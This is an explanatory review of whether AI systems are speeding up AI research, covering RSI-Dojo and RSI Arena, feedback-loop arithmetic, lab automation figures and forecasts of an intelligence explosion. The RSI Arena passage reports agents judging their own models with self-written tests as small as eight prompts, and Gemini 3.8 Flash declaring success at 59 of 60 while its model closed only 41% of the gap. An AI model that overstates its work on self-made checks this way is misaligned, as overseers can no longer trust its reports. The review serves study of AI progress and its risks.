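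Part of the gain is basic reliability. Before this training, the larger Qwen model completed a valid training run in 15 of the 28 combinations, and afterward it did so in all 28. The researchers also made good data easier to find for every model they tested, by downloading in advance recommended datasets and others that agents had used in published runs.

The trained model made no progress on the AIME in the shorter test. RSI-Dojo contains many hard mathematics tasks, but the frontier models had rarely improved a small model on them, so few of those sessions passed the filter.

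RSI-Dojo is a form of the successor loop because it trained new models on recorded work by existing ones. Gao and colleagues did not then have the new models train improved versions of themselves, which they leave for future work. RSI Arena didn't do this either. Its agents trained a separate, smaller model, while the models running the agents stayed the same. A direct test of recursive improvement would have an agent improve the model it runs on, then check whether the new version does the next round of training better. The improvement would have to last more than one round, because self-play methods such as R-Zero improved at first and then declined.

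### Engineering and research judgement

Agents are now very good at improving training code when they can measure the result. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a Claude model has to speed up code that trains a small language model. Successive models have raised the speed-up from about 3 times to about 52 times. The goal is fixed, and the agent can try an idea, time the program and keep the change if it helps, losing little if the idea fails.

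In post-training, an agent also has to decide which experiments are worth running. Gao and colleagues counted how many of each agent's training attempts improved on its earlier ones:

| Agent | Training attempts | Share that improved the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 586 | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 522 | 21% |
| RSI-Dojo's larger model | 175 | 35% |
| GLM-5.2 | 140 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 202 | 49% |

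GPT-5.4 ran many small experiments, often with only a few hundred examples, and seldom fixed the settings that tell a model when to stop. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran about a third as many experiments and scored ten points higher. A high share of successful experiments could also come from trying only safe ideas, but here fewer, better-chosen experiments led to better models.

Agents in RSI Arena also had to decide what counted as a good model. They wrote their own tests, with as few as eight prompts. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote a 60-question test and stopped when its model answered 59 of the questions, although that model had closed only 41% of the gap to NVIDIA's. Astra chose its final first-round model after 43 of the 144 hours and kept training, but never replaced it. It gained another 11 percentage points in the second round, so the first-round model was not the best Astra could produce. Astra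 may have learned from the people's votes about weaknesses that its own tests had missed.

Research is harder still, because nobody supplies the measure of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested this by giving agents the questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering and wrote a paper on each question, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

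Two projects are too few to estimate how often an agent would succeed, and authors may judge a competing paper too harshly. Still, these authors knew the questions better than most reviewers would, and their verdict fits the evidence from RSI Arena, where agents combined known methods into working models within days without needing a new method. An agent with only engineering skill can still be useful to a laboratory if a person decides what to build and judges the result.

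## Whether better models speed up the making of better models

AI agents can already do much of the engineering involved in training a small model. This speeds up AI progress only if it also shortens the work on the largest models. The speed-up can sustain itself only if each new model improves enough at research to offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

The usual name for this process is recursive self-improvement, but people mean different things by it. According to a note from METR (2026), some people, including Elon Musk, apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential, or for development that no longer involves people. These uses run together three separate claims:

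- A loop exists if AI systems help to produce better AI systems.
- The loop raises the rate of progress if new models arrive sooner, or improve more, than they would without that help.
- The loop sustains acceleration by itself if progress keeps speeding up even after the number of researchers and chips stops growing.

Nobody seriously disputes that better models help make better models, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that most technologies have a similar loop. Their paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is about whether the loop leads to what they call self-sustaining acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

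The speed of progress alone doesn't show which of these claims is true. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a more productive research field can advance quickly without self-amplifying feedback, and feedback can become self-amplifying before acceleration is visible. Improvements that spread between companies can also make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single company is.

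### The arithmetic of feedback

Suppose that each unit of progress causes $g$ further units in the next round. One unit of progress from outside the loop then leads to a total of

$$1+g+g^2+g^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-g}$$

units, as long as $g$ is below 1. If $g$ is 0.5, the total is 2, and if $g$ is 0.9, the total is 10. At $g=1$, every round adds another unit, so the total grows without limit at a steady pace. Above 1, every round adds more than the last.

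A loop with $g$ below 1 can therefore still make a large difference, but progress stops if nothing new comes in from outside. $g$ also rises as models take over more of the research and falls as the easy improvements run out, so a period of acceleration can end by itself.

Work that AI can't do sets another limit. If AI does a fraction $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

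$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

If AI makes 60% of the work instant, the remaining 40% still takes its usual time, so the whole job is only $1/0.4=2.5$ times as fast. If AI makes that 60% just ten times as fast, the whole job is about 2.2 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to make 90% of the work instant.

This rule is known as Amdahl's law, and it already affects Anthropic, where human review of code has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder. Agents can learn to review code too, so the limit isn't permanent. But the work that people keep longest is likely to be the hardest to automate.

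### A model of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues divide the feedback into three steps. More capable models add to a laboratory's research effort, more research effort improves its algorithms, and better algorithms lead to more capable models. The paper measures algorithms by efficiency, which doubles when a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute.

The strength of each step is an elasticity, the percentage change in a result when its cause rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1:

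$$r\cdot\varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the response of research effort $R$ to model capability $C$, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency $A$. The return to research, $r$, accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If efficiency has been growing steadily, $r$ equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort.

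Cunningham and colleagues estimate two of the three terms from existing data. They take efficiency and research effort to have both tripled each year, so $r$ is 1. For capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. A model gains about 15 ECI points when its training compute rises tenfold. In the units of the formula, this gives $\varepsilon_{C,A}=6.5$, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

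Acceleration would therefore sustain itself if each ECI point increased research effort by more than $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation, Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

There is very little direct evidence of how much each point helps, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is $4^{1/16}=1.09$, or 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops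 are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

The product of the three terms is about 0.56 in this estimate, so the loop falls well short of sustaining itself. Its effect would still be substantial, because in the long run a 1% increase in research effort from outside the loop would raise efficiency by about 2.3% instead of 1%.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs, as the table shows. It uses other estimates that the paper cites:

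| Assumptions | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|
| Fourfold gain in all research, efficiency triples each year | 0.56 |
| Twofold gain instead of fourfold | 0.28 |
| Fourfold gain for staff only, with staff a third of research costs | 0.19 |
| Fourfold gain in all research, efficiency grows tenfold each year | 1.18 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which favours the lower figures. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Working faster also doesn't shorten the parts of research spent waiting for a computer. But one recent estimate of algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, and it alone would put the loop above the threshold if the fourfold gain were real. Two of the Cunningham team, writing for METR, call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

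The missing term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, can also be estimated from spending. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, the term equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ that compares the effect of better AI researchers with the effect of more of them. Estimates of $\gamma$ from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the threshold, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers if $\gamma$ is 0.3, and all of it if $\gamma$ is 0.15.

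No laboratory publishes the share of its research compute that it uses to run coding models internally. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its share had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. It may still be small, but it can't have stayed negligible for long if growth continued at anything like that rate.

#### Spurts and narrow gains

AI will probably speed up some parts of model development much more than others. Suppose training has two parts that take equal time, and AI speeds up only one. Even if that part took no time at all, the total time would fall only by half. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, the best possible rewrite can only double its speed.

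Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work it is good at and progress then depends on the rest. Claude's 52-fold speed-up of a small training program may be an example. It is a large gain on one part of the work, and nobody has shown that developing a whole frontier model now takes much less time.

An acceleration could also be confined to tasks whose results software can check, such as mathematics and code optimisation. Ability at these tasks is enough to keep the loop going, because improving algorithms is largely a task of this kind. Most economic work is harder to check, so the acceleration could affect the wider economy much less. RL on a model's own attempts works best on checkable tasks, which makes a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one.

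### Whether AI labour can replace computing power

Most estimates of a rapid acceleration assume an enormous increase in AI labour. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a commentary on the automation of AI research, predicts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. The laboratories' supply of chips can't grow as quickly, and AI researchers need chips to test their ideas.

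How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists often describe this with a formula such as

$$R=\left(\tfrac12L^{\rho}+\tfrac12E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $L$ is research labour, $E$ is compute for experiments, and a higher $\rho$ means that one replaces the other more easily. If labour grows 100-fold and compute stays the same, research effort grows as follows:

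| How well labour replaces compute | $\rho$ | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.5 | 30 times |
| Moderately | Close to 0 | 10 times |
| Poorly | −1 | 2 times |

The same workforce could thus make research 30 times as productive or only twice as productive. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the right value from past prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the attempt as inconclusive. One reason is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to get bigger as models do. A large AI workforce can learn a great deal from a fixed number of chips if small experiments reliably predict what will work at full scale, but if only large experiments are informative, extra workers will mostly wait for chips.

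#### How laboratories divide their compute

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research compute went to the final training runs of released models:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
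| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. This supports the view that compute is a bottleneck, because companies probably wouldn't spend most of their budgets on something they could easily replace with more staff. But it also shows where better researchers could save compute. If AI researchers chose experiments well enough to need half as many, the $4.5 billion OpenAI spent outside final training runs would pay for about twice as much research.

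The figures for the two Chinese companies come from stock-market filings and estimates of what each training run cost. The OpenAI figure is less certain because Epoch AI based it on reports about investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and had to assume how OpenAI spread research costs over several years. All three figures measure spending rather than computation. Experiments often leave processors idle, so their share of computation is probably smaller than their share of spending.

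These estimates can't settle the dispute, because they show how companies divided their compute when people did most of the research. An experiment could do much more to settle it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, perhaps using AI labour to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

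#### Compute for training

Compute may also limit how much discoveries help, since some algorithms are useful only at large scale. As an extreme example, Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose capability is $\min(A,T)\cdot T$, where $T$ is training compute. If $A$ and $T$ are both 10, capability is 100, and it stays at 100 if AI researchers raise $A$ to 1,000 without adding training compute. Real algorithms are unlikely to depend this much on scale, but the example shows how research could accelerate without producing better models.

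Better models can also relieve the shortage by bringing in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make better models. This feedback loop could sustain acceleration with less improvement in algorithms, but it works more slowly because companies have to build data centres and buy chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI also points out that the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up the growth of compute much further would require dramatic economic changes.

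### What the laboratories measure

AI laboratories have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. Most measure how much work AI does, which is easier than measuring how much it speeds up the development of better models.

Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and 130 surveyed employees typically estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic says these figures probably overstate the gain. Agents make code easy to produce, so the eighth version of a program may be worth much less than the first, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

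In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which covers more than code. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" still means working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If those models rate AI contributions too generously, the percentages could be much too high, although a consistent bias wouldn't explain such a large rise.

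Despite these increases, Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. This is compatible with the survey because, if people account for a third of research inputs, making each person four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.6.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an automated research intern, a goal it had set the year before. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI published its evidence in *Research acceleration* (2026). One of its figures, 3.1 agent workdays, measures how much work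 the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

OpenAI also has an "RSI Index", which tests models on tasks such as fixing research software, improving training recipes and running machine-learning experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese introduction to recursive self-improvement, warns that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The score therefore can't be read as the share of AI research that a model can do.

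None of these measures shows whether an improved system is better at making the next improvement. Huxiu describes the closest published test, AIDE², in which a system ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successively better versions of itself. The improvements carried over to tasks the system had not seen, but the researchers did not show that later versions were better at improving another version. Wen (2026), in another survey titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, similarly concludes that some systems have become better at producing updates in limited settings, but no study has established improvement that reliably accelerates.

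Outsiders can do little to check the companies' claims. In an October 2026 RAND report, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research AI has automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. They also found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also says in its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

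### The steady capability index

If AI were strongly accelerating AI research, the best models should be improving faster than before. The ECI is one of the few long-running measures of this. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the highest score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch AI estimate, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate rose once, in 2024, and has been steady since.

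Ordinary growth in compute and algorithms can account for this rate. Training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year before 2024. At 15 points for each tenfold increase, that growth would add about 9 to 10 points a year, and a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency would add about 7 more. The total, 16 to 17 points, is slightly above the observed rate, so a recent acceleration isn't needed to explain it. This is only a rough check, because few companies have disclosed the training compute of models released after 2024.

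Steady progress on the ECI can still be fast. Each point represents the same percentage increase in effective compute, so a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. The rate may also have stayed steady because AI's help offset research becoming harder. The index can't show whether this happened or AI made no difference, because there is no comparable industry that works without AI.

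The index is evidence against the idea that self-sustaining acceleration was already well under way by September 2026. Acceleration could still have started too recently to show up in the index, since the measures of automation rose mostly during 2026 and a new model takes months to develop.

### The case for a coming acceleration

People who expect an acceleration can point to how quickly AI has taken over tasks that once seemed to need a researcher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can use a published paper's code and data to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test 15 months later.

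Models' research judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions by Anthropic's staff and by Claude. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, while Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In another experiment, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents nearly solved the problem in 800 hours of combined work, according to Business Standard. People still chose the problem. The agents also had far more working time than the researchers, but a company can buy agents' time much more easily than it can hire researchers.

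If these trends continue, the unautomated share of research will shrink, and under Amdahl's law the last parts to be automated have the largest effect. Going from 60% to 80% automation doubles the maximum speed-up, from 2.5 to 5 times, while going from 80% to 95% quadruples it, to 20 times. One would therefore expect a long period with little visible acceleration even if a large acceleration were coming.

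Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". His colleague Evan Hubinger called it "a present phenomenon" in the broadest sense, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. Both statements are easier to defend if they mean that models now help build better models than if they mean that this process sustains itself. In May 2026, Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028.

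OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On the day the company published its research figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that Willison (2026) identifies as *An Alien Mind*. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), Pachocki argues that faster progress poses new dangers, and he calls for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Huxiu reports that he also thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed responsibly. His call for binding rules on his own employer is harder to dismiss as advertising than claims that make a company's technology sound powerful.

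According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, a September 2026 paper by 22 researchers notes that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects in mid-2028. People outside the AI laboratories are also concerned. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 AI experts surveyed in 2025 said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. This result doesn't show how likely they think an explosion is.

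### The case for steady or slower progress

The sceptics' best evidence is that a large increase in AI labour has not yet visibly changed the rate of progress. Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, makes a similar argument in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, while scores on many benchmarks have risen rapidly.

More research effort might not produce faster progress. In most industries economists have studied, a steady rate of improvement takes an ever larger research effort. Software and AI algorithms seem to follow the same pattern in estimates that leave out feedback from AI itself. Agents' contributions to optimisation may also run out quickly, because agents find the easy improvements first. Cunningham and colleagues call this one of the best arguments against acceleration.

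Agents are weakest at the kind of work that would break this pattern. In Kirgis and colleagues' test of open-ended research, human reviewers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents struggled to decide which hypothesis deserved a week of compute and to recognise when an approach had failed. Neither agent spent even half of its budget, so a larger budget would not have helped. When the agents reviewed their own work, they identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but they largely failed to fix them.

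This result is hard to reconcile with Claude's 64% success rate in research decisions, unless choosing between given options is much easier than running a project for a week. That seems plausible, because whoever sets out the options has already done part of the research, while an agent working alone must also notice that there is a decision to make.

Forecasters outside the laboratories expected less change. In August 2025, METR published forecasts of whether effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting events, gave it 8%. These forecasts are old for this field, and most of the rise in automation at the laboratories came after them.

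Even if acceleration is technically possible, it could meet obstacles outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Safety problems have also led laboratories to pause training. The fast scenario requires research, chips, money and permission to keep pace with one another, and a serious shortage of any one could slow it.

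The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because its measurements show no flattening. This argument is weak, since an S-shaped curve also looks exponential early on. But the sceptics' argument has a similar weakness, because a loop can strengthen before the change is visible in the index. On present evidence, AI is probably raising the productivity of AI research, but probably not by enough to sustain acceleration without more people, chips and money. The next two or three years are much less certain, because the strength of the loop is changing and outsiders can't measure it well.

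### How much comes from RL on self-generated material

The ECI shows no acceleration after 2024 to explain. The acceleration in 2024 is the best candidate for an effect of RL, since it came in the year that OpenAI released o1 and companies began moving large amounts of compute into post-training. But spending on compute was also growing quickly, and no experiment separates the two effects. Part of the acceleration may also have been a one-time gain from giving enough compute to a method that had previously received very little.

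In the rough calculation above, compute accounts for somewhat more than half of the annual gain during the steady growth since then, and better algorithms account for the rest. RL on a model's own attempts falls under both, because a longer RL run uses more compute, while a better training method or set of environments counts as algorithmic progress. The calculation therefore gives no separate figure for RL.

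Individual models give a better idea of how much RL contributes directly. RL accounted for 14 of the 53 points by which MiMo-V2.6-Pro beat its predecessor on the coding test DeepSWE, or about a quarter. This is only one model and one test. A similar contribution to every new model would keep progress steady. To accelerate it, RL would have to contribute more with each generation or shorten the time between generations.

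RL's indirect contribution could be larger. The coding agents that now write most of Anthropic's code owe some of their skill to RL on coding tasks, so part of the benefit of their help comes from RL. Estimating that part would require comparing them with agents that had the same pre-training but no RL, working on the same research, and no laboratory has published such a comparison.

Growth in spending and hardware is easier to see. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. More chips would have improved models even if AI had written none of the code, and they also supply the computing power for the RL runs.

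Self-generated material could strengthen the research loop most through training environments. DeepSeek and Xiaomi already use agents to build and check environments, and a better model can build better ones for its successor. Cunningham and colleagues think a shortage of data could be a bottleneck, but that post-training data may be easier to automate than other kinds. The supply still depends on reliable checks, as Anthropic found when it produced environments faster than it could vet them. If checking improves as quickly as production, each model could contribute more and more to the next. No public measurement yet shows that this has happened.
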